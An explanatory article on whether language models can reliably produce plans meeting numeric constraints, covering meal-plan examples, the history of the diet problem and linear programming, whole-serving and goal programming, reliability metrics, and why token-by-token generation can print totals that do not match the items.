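# Can language models reliably produce plans that meet numeric constraints?

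## What it takes for a plan to meet its numbers

A language model is a program that writes text a fragment at a time, favouring fragments that are likely to follow the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them for many things that must meet a numeric target or limit, such as a week of meals at 2,000 kcal a day, a trip for under $1,500 or a medicine dose within a safe range. Anyone with the right data and a calculator can check these answers, but few users do. A plan can read well even when its numbers are wrong.

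The *artifact* is the finished thing the user asked for, such as a meal plan, an itinerary or a dosing instruction. Suppose a user asks for one day of meals that provide 2,000 kcal and at least 70 g of protein and cost at most $5. Here is one possible answer, with round figures and made-up prices.

| Item | Energy (kcal) | Protein (g) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oats, 100 g | 380 | 13 | $0.50 |
| Milk, 400 g | 240 | 13 | $0.60 |
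| Cooked lentils, 400 g | 560 | 36 | $1.20 |
| Cooked rice, 400 g | 520 | 11 | $0.80 |
| Olive oil, 20 g | 180 | 0 | $0.30 |
| One banana | 110 | 1 | $0.30 |
| Total | 1,990 | 74 | $3.70 |

### Constraints, tolerances and feasibility

Each requirement in the request is a *numeric constraint*, meaning that it applies to a quantity computed from the plan. Each quantity is computed the same way, by multiplying the amount of each item by its energy, protein or price per gram and adding the results.

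Some constraints are stricter than others. If the user has only five dollars, the cost limit is a *hard constraint*, and any violation makes the plan unacceptable. The 2,000 kcal is more naturally a *soft target*, which the plan should come as close to as possible, and a miss counts against the plan in proportion to its size. A *tolerance* is the largest miss that still counts as meeting the target. *Mixed Integer Goal Programming for Personalized Meal Optimization with User-Defined Serving Granularity* (Aguilera Moreno, 2026) compares hard and soft nutrient targets in meal-planning software. One version rejects any meal in which a nutrient is more than 5% off its target. The other accepts misses of any size and minimizes their total, after dividing each miss by its target so that 10 kcal out of 2,000 counts the same as 0.5 g of protein out of 100.

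A plan is *feasible* if it satisfies every hard constraint. The plan above is feasible if its calories may differ from the target by up to 5%. Some requests have no feasible plan, and the reason can be hard to spot because each constraint may be easy to satisfy separately. Someone with only rice and olive oil can reach 2,000 kcal or 70 g of protein, but not both, because that much protein from rice comes with about 3,300 kcal.

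An *optimal* plan is feasible and at least as good as every other feasible plan on some stated objective, such as cost. Recomputing three totals is enough to check whether the plan above is feasible, but the table doesn't show whether another feasible plan would cost less than $3.70.

### Four places where the result can go wrong

The target may be wrong before anyone plans a meal. The figure of 2,000 kcal is a convention: under the US labelling rules in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, most food packages carry a footnote that offers it for "general nutrition advice". An individual's needs can lie well away from it. The National Academies' *Dietary Reference Intakes for Energy* (2023), the reference work for planning diets in the United States and Canada, takes the example of a 22-year-old woman who is 165 cm tall, weighs 63 kg and has a "low active" way of life. The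 equation for her group is

575.77 − 7.01 × age + 6.60 × height + 12.14 × weight,

which comes to 2,275 kcal a day. The standard error is 241 kcal, so about 68% of women with her characteristics need between 2,034 and 2,516 kcal, and 95% need between 1,803 and 2,747. Her activity category is itself a judgement. If she belongs among the "inactive", the National Academies equation for that group gives about 2,112 kcal. Most nutrients have a safe range between too little and too much, but energy has none, since eating above or below one's requirement changes body weight. The remedy is to start from the estimate, watch the scale and adjust.

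Inaccurate food data can also make a plan miss its numbers. The table puts cooked lentils at 140 kcal per 100 g, roughly what Atwater factors give. Much food data rests on these factors, which are standard energy values per gram of protein, fat and carbohydrate. In *Metabolizable Energy Value of Chickpeas and Lentils in the Human Diet*, Novotny, Henderson and Baer (2025) fed 18 adults controlled diets with and without lentils and measured the energy they consumed and excreted. A 98.5 g serving of lentils supplied 119 kcal, 13.6% to 16.0% less than the calculated value, depending on the version of the factors. By that measurement, the 400 g of lentils in the plan would supply about 77 kcal less than the table gives.

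Protein varies too. *Proximate Analysis and Nutritional Evaluation of Twenty Canadian Lentils* gives a range of 26.5% to 31.6% of dry weight across varieties. If dry matter makes up about 30% of cooked lentils, the 400 g portion contains between 32 and 38 g of protein. At the low end, the day's total falls just below 70 g, and the plan misses its protein minimum even though the planner made no mistake.

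Cruder data errors are easy to make. Dry lentils have two to three times the energy of cooked ones per gram, so "100 g of lentils" is ambiguous. Food databases mostly describe raw foods, according to *Digital and Technology-Enabled Approaches in Dietary Assessment*, and analysts estimate cooked dishes with correction factors for water and nutrient losses, which add errors. Databases also give different values for the same food, which *Improvement of Methodology for Manual Energy Intake Estimation From Passive Capture Devices* lists among the reasons nutritionists looking at the same meals reached different totals. Package labels can legally be inexact. The eCFR treats a food as misbranded if its calories exceed the declared value by more than 20%, or if its naturally occurring protein falls below 80% of the declared value, with some further allowance for laboratory error.

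The arithmetic can be wrong even when every entry is right. For example, someone might add the six energy figures in the table and get an incorrect total of 2,090, or multiply 140 kcal by four and write 460 instead of 560.

Finally, a plan can contain the wrong items even when its sums are right. The items may add up correctly to 2,400 kcal when the request called for a different total. Less obviously, a plan may stay within every stated limit and still be unusable because the user cannot digest milk or will not eat 400 g of lentils in a day.

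A *solver* is a program that searches for values satisfying stated constraints, and it can often prove that its answer is optimal or that no answer exists. It removes arithmetic errors, apart from negligible rounding. It also prevents wrong choices, but only those that someone has written constraints to rule out. Without a constraint on milk, for example, it may include milk in the plan. It can't correct a wrong target or wrong data, since it takes both as given, and it may even make a data error worse. If the table overstates the protein in some cheap food, a search for the cheapest plan will tend to include more of that food.

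### Why many constraints are harder than one

The one-day plan in the example has three constraints, so a week-long plan with the same limits on each day has 21. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), which studies constraints on text, distinguishes the share of individual constraints a model satisfies from the share of answers that satisfy all their constraints. Only the second share matters to a user with hard constraints, and it can be far lower.

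If each of *k* constraints holds with probability *q*, independently of the others, then all of them hold with probability *q* to the power *k*. If *q* is 95%, ten constraints all hold about 60% of the time, twenty about 36%, and the weekly plan's 21 constraints about 34%. For twenty constraints to all hold 95% of the time, each must hold about 99.7% of the time.

These figures are only a guide, because real constraints are not independent. If a model meets each of ten constraints 95% of the time, the share of plans that meet all ten could be anywhere from 50%, if no plan fails more than one, to 95%, if the same plans fail all ten.

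In meal planning, links between constraints can make a plan more or less likely to meet them all than if failures were independent. One wrong portion of lentils throws off energy, protein and cost together, which concentrates the failures in fewer plans. Some constraints are also nearly guaranteed once others hold. Aguilera Moreno derives gram targets from a calorie target, so a 600 kcal meal with 30% of its energy from protein, 45% from carbohydrate and 25% from fat needs 45 g, 67.5 g and 16.7 g respectively. A meal that meets those three targets also provides 600 kcal. But constraints can conflict. Adding eggs to raise the protein also raises the calories and the cost, and correcting one total can push another over its limit. For text constraints, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *ComplexIF* that joint success was somewhat higher than independence would predict, because failures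 clustered in the same hard tasks.

### How the tolerance changes the score

A success rate means little unless the tolerance is stated. Suppose a planner's daily totals are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 2,000 kcal and a standard deviation of 200 kcal. Each row below applies a different definition of success to this same planner.

| Tolerance | Single days that pass | Weeks in which all seven days pass |
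|---|---|---|
| 5% (1,900 to 2,100 kcal) | 38% | 0.1% |
| 10% (1,800 to 2,200 kcal) | 68% | 7% |
| 20% (1,600 to 2,400 kcal) | 95% | 72% |

Whether a plan is scored by day or by week matters about as much. The same planner's weekly averages fall within 5% of the target 81% of the time, because a day at 1,700 kcal and a day at 2,300 cancel out. If the planner is consistently biased, with daily totals centred on 1,800 kcal instead of 2,000, the share of single days within 10% of the target falls from 68% to 48%.

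The right tolerance depends on what the number is for. A tolerance much tighter than the precision of the data is hard to justify for meals, because the lentils alone use up 77 of the 100 kcal that a 5% tolerance allows. For the maximum dose of a medicine, the upper tolerance should be zero.

### What "reliably" means

One plan that meets its constraints is weak evidence that the next one will, so the obvious way to measure reliability is to make many requests and calculate the share that produce a plan meeting every constraint within the stated tolerance.

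Planners with the same average success rate can behave very differently, though. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines reliability as reproducible success over repeated runs, and sorts tasks into those a system always, sometimes or never solves. Suppose two planners both succeed 80% of the time. One always succeeds on 80 requests out of 100 and always fails on the other 20, while the other has an 80% chance of success on every request. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses pass^k, the probability that *k* runs of the same task all succeed. For five runs, the first planner scores 80% and the second scores about 33% (0.8^5), if its runs are independent.

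*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate. The first planner gets a perfect 1 and the second gets 0.36. But a planner that failed every time would also get 1, so consistency is only useful alongside a decent success rate.

It also matters whether the user can see a failure. Rabanser and colleagues treat predictability as a separate dimension of reliability. In their account, a system's stated confidence should help the user decide whether to act on a result, check it or leave the task to someone else. When Aguilera Moreno's software is given a protein target of 80 g and foods that can supply only 62 g, it returns a message with both figures. A meal plan that ends with "Total: 2,000 kcal" when its items add up to 1,740 gives no such warning. A plan without portion sizes is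 worse, because nobody can compute its totals. In the scoring for *ShanLiangRen* (2026), a meal-planning system, nutrient goals in such plans count as unverifiable. A planner that fails one time in ten but flags each failure may well be more useful than one that fails one time in twenty and flags none.

### Three ways to produce the plan

In *direct generation* the language model writes the final plan itself, including the foods, portions and totals, without a solver or calculator. A chatbot with no tools attached works this way, and any of the four errors can occur. The model also generates the total as text, so the total is not an independent check on the items above it.

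With *draft and repair*, the model writes a plan, and a *verifier*, which is an ordinary program, looks up each item, recomputes the totals and reports which constraints fail. For instance, it might report that the plan has 58 g of protein when the minimum is 70 g. The model revises the plan and the verifier checks it again, until it passes or the attempts run out. The verifier catches wrong sums, and if no plan passes, the failure is visible. The model still has to find better items, and any errors in the verifier's food data carry over into its totals.

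The remaining way is to have the model state the problem and leave the numbers to a solver. The model writes a *formulation*, which consists of variables (grams of each food), constraints (energy, protein, cost) and an objective, such as the lowest cost. The diet problem in this form dates from the 1940s and became a standard case of linear programming, a method for problems built from weighted sums. If the formulation is right, the solver's plan satisfies every constraint. If the model has written "at most 70 g of protein" where the user asked for at least 70, the plan will satisfy the formulation but may contain too little protein. The important measure is therefore *fidelity*, the share of returned solutions that a verifier accepts as correct for the user's original problem.

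## The diet problem and what a solver guarantees

The diet problem is to find the cheapest mix of foods that supplies enough of every nutrient. The economist George Stigler published a version of it in 1945, and in 1947 it became the first large test of the simplex method, George Dantzig's new way to solve such problems. A version with two foods can be solved by hand, and it shows what a solver can prove and what depends on the person or language model that wrote the problem down.

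### The linear program

For each food *j*, let *xⱼ* be the amount in the diet and *cⱼ* its price per unit. Let *aᵢⱼ* be the amount of nutrient *i* in one unit of food *j*, and *bᵢ* the amount of that nutrient a person needs. The problem is then to

minimize Σⱼ *cⱼxⱼ*

subject to Σⱼ *aᵢⱼxⱼ* ≥ *bᵢ* for every nutrient *i*,

and *xⱼ* ≥ 0 for every food *j*.

The first line is the total cost, the second is one constraint per nutrient, and the third rules out negative portions. Without the third, a search could lower the cost by assigning negative portions to expensive foods.

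The program is linear because every total is a weighted sum, so twice the rice costs twice as much and has twice the protein. Bulk discounts make the cost nonlinear, and nutritional requirements can be nonlinear too. *The "Stigler Gap"* (Locks, 1980) describes a model of Nigerian diets that needed a nonlinear constraint because it chose the quality and quantity of protein together.

Here is a small example with dry foods and made-up prices.

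| Per 100 g | Energy (kcal) | Protein (g) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 360 | 7 | $0.20 |
| Lentils | 350 | 25 | $0.40 |

Someone needs at least 2,000 kcal and at least 70 g of protein a day. If *r* and *l* are the amounts of rice and lentils in units of 100 g, the program is to minimize 0.20*r* + 0.40*l* subject to

360*r* + 350*l* ≥ 2,000 (energy)

7*r* + 25*l* ≥ 70 (protein)

with neither amount below zero.

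Rice is the cheaper source of energy and lentils are the cheaper source of protein. A diet of rice alone takes 1 kg to reach 70 g of protein and costs $2.00. A diet of lentils alone takes 571 g to reach 2,000 kcal and costs $2.29. Solving the two constraints as equations gives the mix that meets both exactly, about 389 g of rice and 171 g of lentils, which costs $1.46.

### Stigler's answer by trial

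Stigler had the prices of 77 foods and nine daily requirements from a 1943 National Research Council report, including 3,000 kcal, 70 g of protein and 75 mg of vitamin C. He had no general way to solve the problem. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes his remark that there did not appear to be "any direct method of finding the minimum".

So he cut the list down. Stigler first dropped any food if another gave more of every nutrient per dollar, as Bassi (1976) explains in *The Diet Problem Revisited*. The data table in Google's *The Stigler Diet Problem*, a tutorial for the company's solver software, has many such cases. For example, macaroni can be dropped because a dollar of enriched flour supplies at least as much of all nine nutrients. Next, Stigler dropped any food if a mixture of two others gave more of every nutrient for the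 same money, which left nine foods. In *George Dantzig*, an interview with Lustig, Dantzig says that Stigler then examined a "handful" of the 510 possible ways to combine them.

The cheapest diet Stigler found cost $39.93 a year at August 1939 prices, or about 11 cents a day. He didn't claim that it was the cheapest possible, but he gave reasons for thinking that nobody could improve on it by more than a few dollars a year. The possible saving turned out to be far smaller than that.

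### The simplex method and 120 days of arithmetic

Dantzig had been planning operations for the US Air Force, and by 1947 he had a method and wanted to test it on a real problem. A colleague suggested the work of Jerry Cornfield, whom the Army had once asked for an adequate diet for soldiers at low cost. Cornfield had the data but no way to find the cheapest adequate diet. Dantzig asked who else had worked on the problem and found Stigler's paper.

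On a graph with rice on one axis and lentils on the other, each constraint is a straight line with the acceptable diets on one side of it. Together the lines enclose a region with straight edges and corners. If a cheapest diet exists, at least one corner has that lowest cost, so the simplex method checks only corners. It starts at one corner and moves along an edge to a neighbouring corner whenever the move lowers the cost. It stops when no neighbouring corner is cheaper.

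In the two-food example, the method could start with a kilogram of rice at $2.00. Each 100 g of lentils supplies as much protein as 357 g of rice, so replacing that rice with lentils saves about 31 cents. The swaps can continue until energy falls to 2,000 kcal, at 171 g of lentils and a cost of $1.46. The only other move from there is to add lentils while holding energy constant. Each additional 100 g of lentils would then replace only 97 g of rice and raise the cost by about 21 cents, so the method stops.

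With 77 foods and nine nutrients, there are about 460 billion candidate corners, though most violate some constraint. In the autumn of 1947, Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards had nine clerks work through Stigler's data on hand-operated desk calculators. According to Dantzig's 1990 recollection, quoted by Conversable Economist, each clerk took eight or nine of the 77 columns of numbers, and the job took about 120 man-days.

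The optimum was $39.69 a year, 24 cents less than the cost of Stigler's diet. Google's software, run on Google's version of the same data, gives $39.66 after 14 steps and one millisecond. The three-cent difference may come from rounding in the hand calculation. The amounts below are converted to grams a day from Stigler's purchases, as Locks lists them, and from Google's solution.

| Food | Stigler's diet (g per day) | Optimal diet (g per day) |
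|---|---|---|
| Wheat flour | 460 | 372 |
| Dried navy beans | 354 | 469 |
| Cabbage | 138 | 137 |
| Spinach | 29 | 28 |
| Evaporated milk | 64 | 0 |
| Beef liver | 0 | 3 |

### The certificate

A solver can prove that no cheaper diet exists by putting a price on each nutrient, whereas trying one diet after another can never prove it.

In the rice and lentil example, let a kilocalorie be worth $0.000336 and a gram of protein $0.0113. The nutrients in 100 g of rice are then worth

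360 × 0.000336 + 7 × 0.0113 = $0.20,

and those in 100 g of lentils are worth

350 × 0.000336 + 25 × 0.0113 = $0.40.

Both figures equal what the food costs in the shop. Any mix of the two foods therefore costs exactly as much as the nutrients in it are worth. An adequate mix has at least 2,000 kcal and 70 g of protein, and these are worth

2,000 × 0.000336 + 70 × 0.0113 = $1.46.

So no adequate mix can cost less than $1.46. Since 389 g of rice and 171 g of lentils cost $1.46, that mix is optimal. These nutrient prices are a *certificate* of optimality, which anyone can check with a calculator, without trusting the solver or knowing how it works.

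The same argument works in general. If we assign each nutrient a nonnegative price so that no food's nutrients are worth more than the food costs, then every adequate diet costs at least as much as the required nutrients are worth. By strong duality, a basic theorem of linear programming, whenever an optimal diet exists, some set of such prices makes this lower bound equal to that diet's cost.

The certificate also shows quickly whether another food could lower the cost of the diet. Suppose the shop sells oats with 380 kcal and 13 g of protein per 100 g for $0.50. At the nutrient prices above, the nutrients in 100 g of oats are worth about 27 cents, so adding oats can't lower the cost unless the price of 100 g falls below that.

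Google's figures are enough to work out the same kind of certificate for Stigler's problem. Only five nutrients have a price above zero: energy, calcium, riboflavin, and vitamins A and C. Riboflavin accounts for about 4.4 of the 10.9 cents a day. Protein's price is zero because the diet contains 147 g and only 70 g is required. At these prices, a dollar's worth of evaporated milk contains about 96 cents' worth of nutrients. Stigler spent $3.84 a year on it, about 17 cents more than its nutrients were worth, which accounts for most of his error.

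The prices have a practical use as well, because they give the cost of changing a requirement. Raising the protein minimum from 70 g to 80 g adds ten times $0.0113, or about 11 cents, to the rice and lentil diet. (This holds only up to about 143 g. Beyond that point the best diet is lentils alone and the prices change.)

### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof covers the constraints and data given to the solver. According to Locks, once the model and data are fixed, an unacceptable result is impossible unless one of them contains an error. That exception covers many cases.

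Taste is the most obvious omission. The optimal diet in the table above includes 469 g of dried beans a day, over a pound, and is if anything worse to eat than Stigler's. Stigler knew his diet was unappealing and wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone." The low-cost diets that dietitians drew up at the time cost two or three times as much. He attributed the difference to palatability, variety, the prestige of certain foods and other cultural matters, and thought it useful to separate their cost from the cost of staying healthy.

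The diets are monotonous because, at a corner, the number of foods can't exceed the number of constraints, not counting the ones that only rule out negative amounts. With nine nutrients, there is always an optimal diet with nine foods or fewer, even if the shop sells thousands. Both diets in the table have five. Bassi solved an updated problem with 117 foods and 16 nutrients at July 1975 prices, and the answer had seven foods, including two kinds of flour. Adding foods to the list either lowers the cost or leaves it unchanged, but it doesn't make the diet more varied.

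Bassi's figures also show how a missing constraint can harm health. The cheapest diet that met the 1975 allowances for Stigler's nine nutrients cost $139.14 a year, while the cheapest that met the requirements for all 16 nutrients cost $159.58. The $139.14 diet must therefore fall short on at least one of the other seven nutrients. A solver given only the nine requirements would still correctly report that diet as optimal.

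In the early 1950s, Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer at the RAND Corporation choose his meals. He gave it a list of over 500 foods and a limit of 1,500 kcal a day. Cost didn't matter to him, but he wanted to feel full, so he had it maximize the total weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it.

Dantzig's first solution was a bit odd but edible, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source listed vinegar as having no water, so by the program's measure it was extremely filling. He removed it from the list, and the next solution had 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. The program had no upper limit on salt because his doctor had assumed people would know not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day and then got two pounds of bran. When he capped the bran,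 two pounds of blackstrap molasses replaced it. His wife Anne, who had been reading the menus, then picked out the good ideas and put him on her own diet, on which he lost 22 pounds.

(The story varies. In the interview with Lustig, Dantzig remembered only a couple of gallons of vinegar and a limit of two cubes.)

The vinegar result came from a data error and the bouillon result from a missing constraint. The program exposed both flaws because it searches for extremes. A person planning a menu would probably never have noticed the vinegar error, because no one would consider drinking enough vinegar for it to matter. Dantzig also had to guess at an objective, and dry weight is only a rough stand-in for feeling full. He recalled that upper bounds on variables in linear programming began with the cap on bouillon cubes.

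An optimal plan is also fragile because it sits exactly on its limits. The rice and lentil diet has exactly 70 g of protein. If the lentils really contain 22.5 g per 100 g instead of 25 g, the diet has under 66 g. Stigler recognized this sort of problem in his own data, noting that one variety of apple had four times as much vitamin C as another.

Dantzig named the complaint that nobody knows the exact values of the inputs when Lustig asked him for the most invalid criticism of optimization. He has a point in this example, since a margin of safety is just another number in the program, though someone has to think of including it. Asking for 75 g of protein instead of 70 g raises the cost by less than six cents, and the diet still has 70 g if the lentils are the poorer kind.

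### Adding habit and variety

The usual remedy for inedible diets is to add more constraints. Locks priced 392 foods in the supermarkets of Stillwater, Oklahoma, in January 1976, and planned a month of meals for a moderately active man. His first model set upper and lower limits on nearly all of 11 nutrients and allowed each food at most 90 times in the month, or once a meal. The resulting diet had 20 foods and cost about 52 cents a day. White sugar and brown sugar both appeared at every meal, and chocolate snaps and vanilla wafers at nearly every one, because the calorie requirement was the hard one to meet cheaply and sugar is a cheap source of calories.

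The second model added rules about taste and habit. Dietitians give each food a separation rating, the minimum number of meals that should pass between servings. A food with a rating of eight can appear in at most one meal out of nine, or ten times a month. Locks converted every food's rating into a limit like this. He also required at least 60 servings each of milk and meat and at least 90 of vegetables, allowed at most four candy bars, and paired certain foods, so that every serving of fish came with tartar sauce.

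This diet had 68 foods and cost $1.15 a day, and two nutrition consultants thought it relatively good. Locks calls the 63-cent difference the "Stigler gap", the extra cost of eating something tolerable. It is larger than the cost of the nutrition itself, which is 52 cents. He warned that the figure depends on local prices and the rules he chose.

Of the 68 foods, 56 were at their upper limits. The program used each cheap food as often as the rules allowed before adding the next cheapest, so the diet was only as varied as the limits required.

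Another approach is to maximize enjoyment instead of minimizing cost. *The Cost of Decent Subsistence* describes estimating how much people like each food depending on how often they eat it, then maximizing total preference within a budget and a set of dietary requirements. This requires data on preferences, and the program is no longer linear.

The US government uses a related idea to set food aid. The Thrifty Food Plan is a model diet from the Department of Agriculture (USDA), and its cost determines the maximum benefit in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). In a typical month of 2023, about 42 million people received SNAP benefits. According to the *Thrifty Food Plan Calculator* (Tufts University, 2025), the optimization model selects the diet most similar to what healthy eaters in the US already consume, subject to constraints on cost, nutrients and practicality. The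 practicality constraints include limits on breakfast foods, eggs, lentils and beans. Without such limits, the solution to Stigler's problem contains large amounts of beans.

The rules and the budget in such a model are matters of judgement, and a lot of money can depend on them. The 2021 revision of the plan raised SNAP benefits by an average of 21%. USDA released the optimization code and input data with *Thrifty Food Plan, 2021*, so others can rerun the model. *Variations on the Thrifty Food Plan* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used models and data that replicate the official ones. But GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that USDA had not transparently documented or analyzed all its methodological decisions. The published code lets others check that the solver worked correctly, but it doesn't explain the reasons for a particular limit, such as one on eggs.

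### When no plan exists

Each added constraint rules out some diets, and eventually none may be left. The program is then *infeasible*, which a solver can often prove with the same sort of certificate. Suppose the person in the rice and lentil example has only $1.40 to spend. The nutrient prices above show that every adequate mix costs at least $1.46, so none fits the budget.

Knowing that the problem is infeasible is useful, but someone who has to eat also needs to know what to change. The nutrient prices suggest three options. At $1.40 the person is about six cents short, and can spend that much more, accept about 5.5 g less protein, or accept about 186 kcal less energy. The program has no information about which of these the person would find acceptable.

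Real requirements can conflict in the same way. Aguilera Moreno cites work on infant feeding in which the available foods could supply at most 63% of the recommended iron. If the full recommendation is a hard constraint, a solver returns no diet, though a diet with 63% of the iron is presumably better than none.

### Whole servings

The solution to a linear program can include fractional amounts. These are fine for rice and lentils if the cook has a scale, but 1.7 eggs is impractical. Requiring some amounts to be whole numbers turns the problem into an *integer program*, which is much harder to solve in general because the best whole-number plan may not be at a corner or even next to one.

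The standard method is *branch and bound*. Suppose rice and lentils come only in 100 g packets that must be eaten whole, and the minimums are still the original 2,000 kcal and 70 g of protein. The method first ignores the whole-packet requirement, which gives 3.89 units of rice and 1.71 of lentils for $1.46. The amount of rice must be a whole number, so it is either at most three units or at least four, and the method solves each case separately.

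- With at most three units of rice, the cheapest diet costs $1.65, with fractional lentils still allowed.
- With at least four units of rice, the cheapest has 1.68 units of lentils and costs $1.47. This branch splits again.
  - With at most one unit of lentils, the cost is at least $1.69.
  - With at least two, the cheapest diet has four units of rice and two of lentils. Both are whole numbers, and it costs $1.60.

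The cheapest plan is 400 g of rice and 200 g of lentils, for $1.60. The solver doesn't need to search the other two branches because no plan in them can cost less than $1.65, and ruling them out proves that no cheaper plan exists. Requiring whole packets adds 14 cents to the cost.

With many foods, the number of branches can become very large. Locks used about eight hours of computer time and 75,000 steps on his two models without finishing the search. He could still judge how good his diets were, because dropping the whole-number rule can't raise the minimum cost. The fractional optimum for the first diet was $15.45 a month, and his whole-serving diet cost $15.55. For the more varied diet, the figures were $34.50 and $34.51. He had therefore proved that no whole-serving diet could save more than ten cents a month on the first or one cent on the second, though not that either diet was optimal.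 Solvers still report this kind of gap when they run out of time.

Diet tools such as Optifood commonly round the fractional answer instead, according to Aguilera Moreno. This sometimes works, as in the example here, where rounding to the nearest packet also gives four and two. But rounding treats each food separately, and the errors can add up in the same direction. If rounding reduces two foods that both supply protein, the plan may fall below its protein minimum, and the solver's guarantee no longer applies because it covered only the plan before rounding.

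### Soft targets

*Goal programming* avoids infeasibility by allowing misses and counting them. Each nutrient total no longer has to reach its target *Tᵢ*. Instead the program has two extra variables for each nutrient, a shortfall *dᵢ*⁻ and an excess *dᵢ*⁺, which make up the difference:

Σⱼ *aᵢⱼxⱼ* + *dᵢ*⁻ − *dᵢ*⁺ = *Tᵢ*.

The program minimizes the sum of (*dᵢ*⁻ + *dᵢ*⁺) / *Tᵢ* over all the nutrients. Any portions satisfy these equations if the shortfalls and excesses are large enough, so the program always has a solution as long as the limits on the portions don't conflict. Aguilera Moreno combines this approach with whole-number servings.

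If 2,000 kcal and 70 g of protein are now exact targets in the 100 g packet example, too much of either counts against the plan just as too little does.

| Packets of rice and lentils | Energy miss | Protein miss | Sum of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 220 kcal short (11.0%) | 1 g over (1.4%) | 12.4% |
| 4 and 2 | 140 kcal over (7.0%) | 8 g over (11.4%) | 18.4% |
| 5 and 1 | 150 kcal over (7.5%) | 10 g short (14.3%) | 21.8% |

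The solver correctly reports three packets of rice and two of lentils as the optimal plan, but this plan falls 220 kcal short of the 2,000 kcal target. Anyone who needed at least 2,000 kcal would be better off with four packets of rice and two of lentils, the plan that the hard-constraint version chose. A program that always returns an answer may return a plan that misses the target, and the solver will report it as optimal just as it would a plan that meets the target.

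The result also depends on how the program adds up the misses. If it added kilocalories and grams without dividing each by its target, it would choose four and two, because 140 + 8 is less than 220 + 1. Neither scoring rule is correct in itself, and others are possible, such as giving shortfalls more weight than excesses or minimizing the single largest miss. Aguilera Moreno cites a comparison by Gerdessen and de Vries, with 144 Dutch foods and 19 nutrients, in which the choice of rule significantly changed what was in the diet.

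Smaller packets would help more than any change in the scoring. If the food came in 25 g packets, 375 g of rice and 175 g of lentils would give 1,962.5 kcal and exactly 70 g of protein, missing the targets by a total of less than 2%.

### How often whole-serving plans hit their targets

Aguilera Moreno tested these methods on 270 randomly generated meal-planning problems. Each had 8, 15 or 25 available foods, drawn from a bank of 30, and targets for energy, protein, carbohydrate and fat. A third of the problems allowed up to ten servings of each food, and another third allowed up to four. The last third required one to three servings of every available food, whether or not it suited the targets.

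Running three methods on every meal gave 810 runs. The first method was goal programming with whole servings. The second solved the same goal program with fractional servings and then rounded them. The third used whole servings with hard limits, and accepted only meals in which all four totals were within 5% of target.

| Method | Problems with a plan | Median largest miss, among plans returned |
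|---|---|---|
| Whole-serving goal programming | 100% | 6.3% |
| Fractional goal programming, then rounding | 100% | 21.6% |
| Whole servings, hard 5% limits | 48% | 4.0% |

Whole-serving goal programming beat rounding in 66% of the 270 problems and tied in the rest. It could not have done worse, because a rounded plan is one of the whole-serving plans that the goal program searches, so the informative results are how often and by how much it won. It won 98% of the time when the meal could leave out some foods, but the two methods nearly always tied when the meal had to include every food, because there was little room to choose.

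The methods are compared by the sum of their misses, and a user may not notice when one has a smaller sum. In one worked example, a 600 kcal meal from five foods, rounding left protein 9.8% short. The goal program had a smaller total miss, but its fat was 9.7% over. Someone with a 5% tolerance would reject both meals, and the version with hard constraints showed that no acceptable meal existed.

The third method found a plan for 48% of the problems because the other 52% had no whole-serving meal within 5% of all four targets. Aguilera Moreno calls the method unreliable for interactive use, but no method could have passed that test more often. The goal program returned a plan for every problem, and in at least half of them its plan missed some target by 6.3% or more. It can also miss the 5% limit when another plan would meet it, because it minimizes the total miss, and one miss of 10% adds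 up to less than four misses of 4%.

All 90 problems that required every food were impossible to solve within 5% of the targets, and most of the other impossible problems had only eight foods to choose from. When no foods were compulsory, the goal program's largest miss was typically 1.4% with 15 foods and 0.3% with 25. Aguilera Moreno concludes that requiring whole servings doesn't reduce accuracy once there are 15 or more foods, which is slightly too strong. In all 165 problems where fractional servings could hit every target exactly, the whole-serving plan missed by at least a little, and most of those problems had 15 foods or more. The median miss, summed over the four targets, was 2.4%, which is smaller than the uncertainty in the food data. Solving took 13 milliseconds with eight foods and about a second with 25.

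A worse case was a request for a 600 kcal meal with at least one serving of each of eight foods, including olive oil, avocado, salmon and eggs. The "best" plan the program returned had 770 kcal, 28% over the target, and more than twice the fat requested. Aguilera Moreno's software warns the user when targets are too high for the foods, but not when required servings push a total too high, so here the only sign of trouble is the list of missed targets that comes with the plan.

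A planner could run the hard version first and use the goal program only if the hard version has no solution. The user would then get a plan within tolerance whenever one exists, and otherwise the closest plan, labelled as outside tolerance.

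## How a language model arrives at the numbers it writes

A language model without tools writes a plan from top to bottom, predicting each number as the text that comes next, whereas a solver can change any portion until it returns the plan.

### One token at a time

Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are short strings such as a common word, a piece of a longer word or a few digits. To produce a token, the model runs the text so far through a fixed series of layers, which calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks a token, usually at random but favouring more probable ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

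Suppose a user asks for a day of vegan meals with 2,000 kcal. After "Oats," the model might write "60 g" because that is a common portion. It then writes the energy, which should be the energy per gram of oats multiplied by 60. The model has no food table or calculator, so it relies on what it learned in training. It fills in the other foods the same way. After the word "Total", the model predicts one more number. The items above it influence the prediction, but so does the request, since a plan for 2,000 kcal usually ends with a total close to 2,000.

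Here is an invented result, next to the energy each portion would have at ordinary food-table values.

| Item | Energy printed by the model (kcal) | Energy from a food table (kcal) |
|---|---|---|
| Oats, 60 g | 250 | 228 |
| Cooked lentils, 300 g | 400 | 420 |
| Cooked rice, 450 g | 500 | 585 |
| Olive oil, 30 g | 240 | 270 |
| Two bananas | 220 | 220 |
| Actual sum of the column | 1,610 | 1,723 |
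| Total printed by the model | 2,000 | |

The plan has three different totals. The total on the last line meets the target exactly, the printed figures add up to 1,610 kcal, and the food itself contains about 1,723 kcal.

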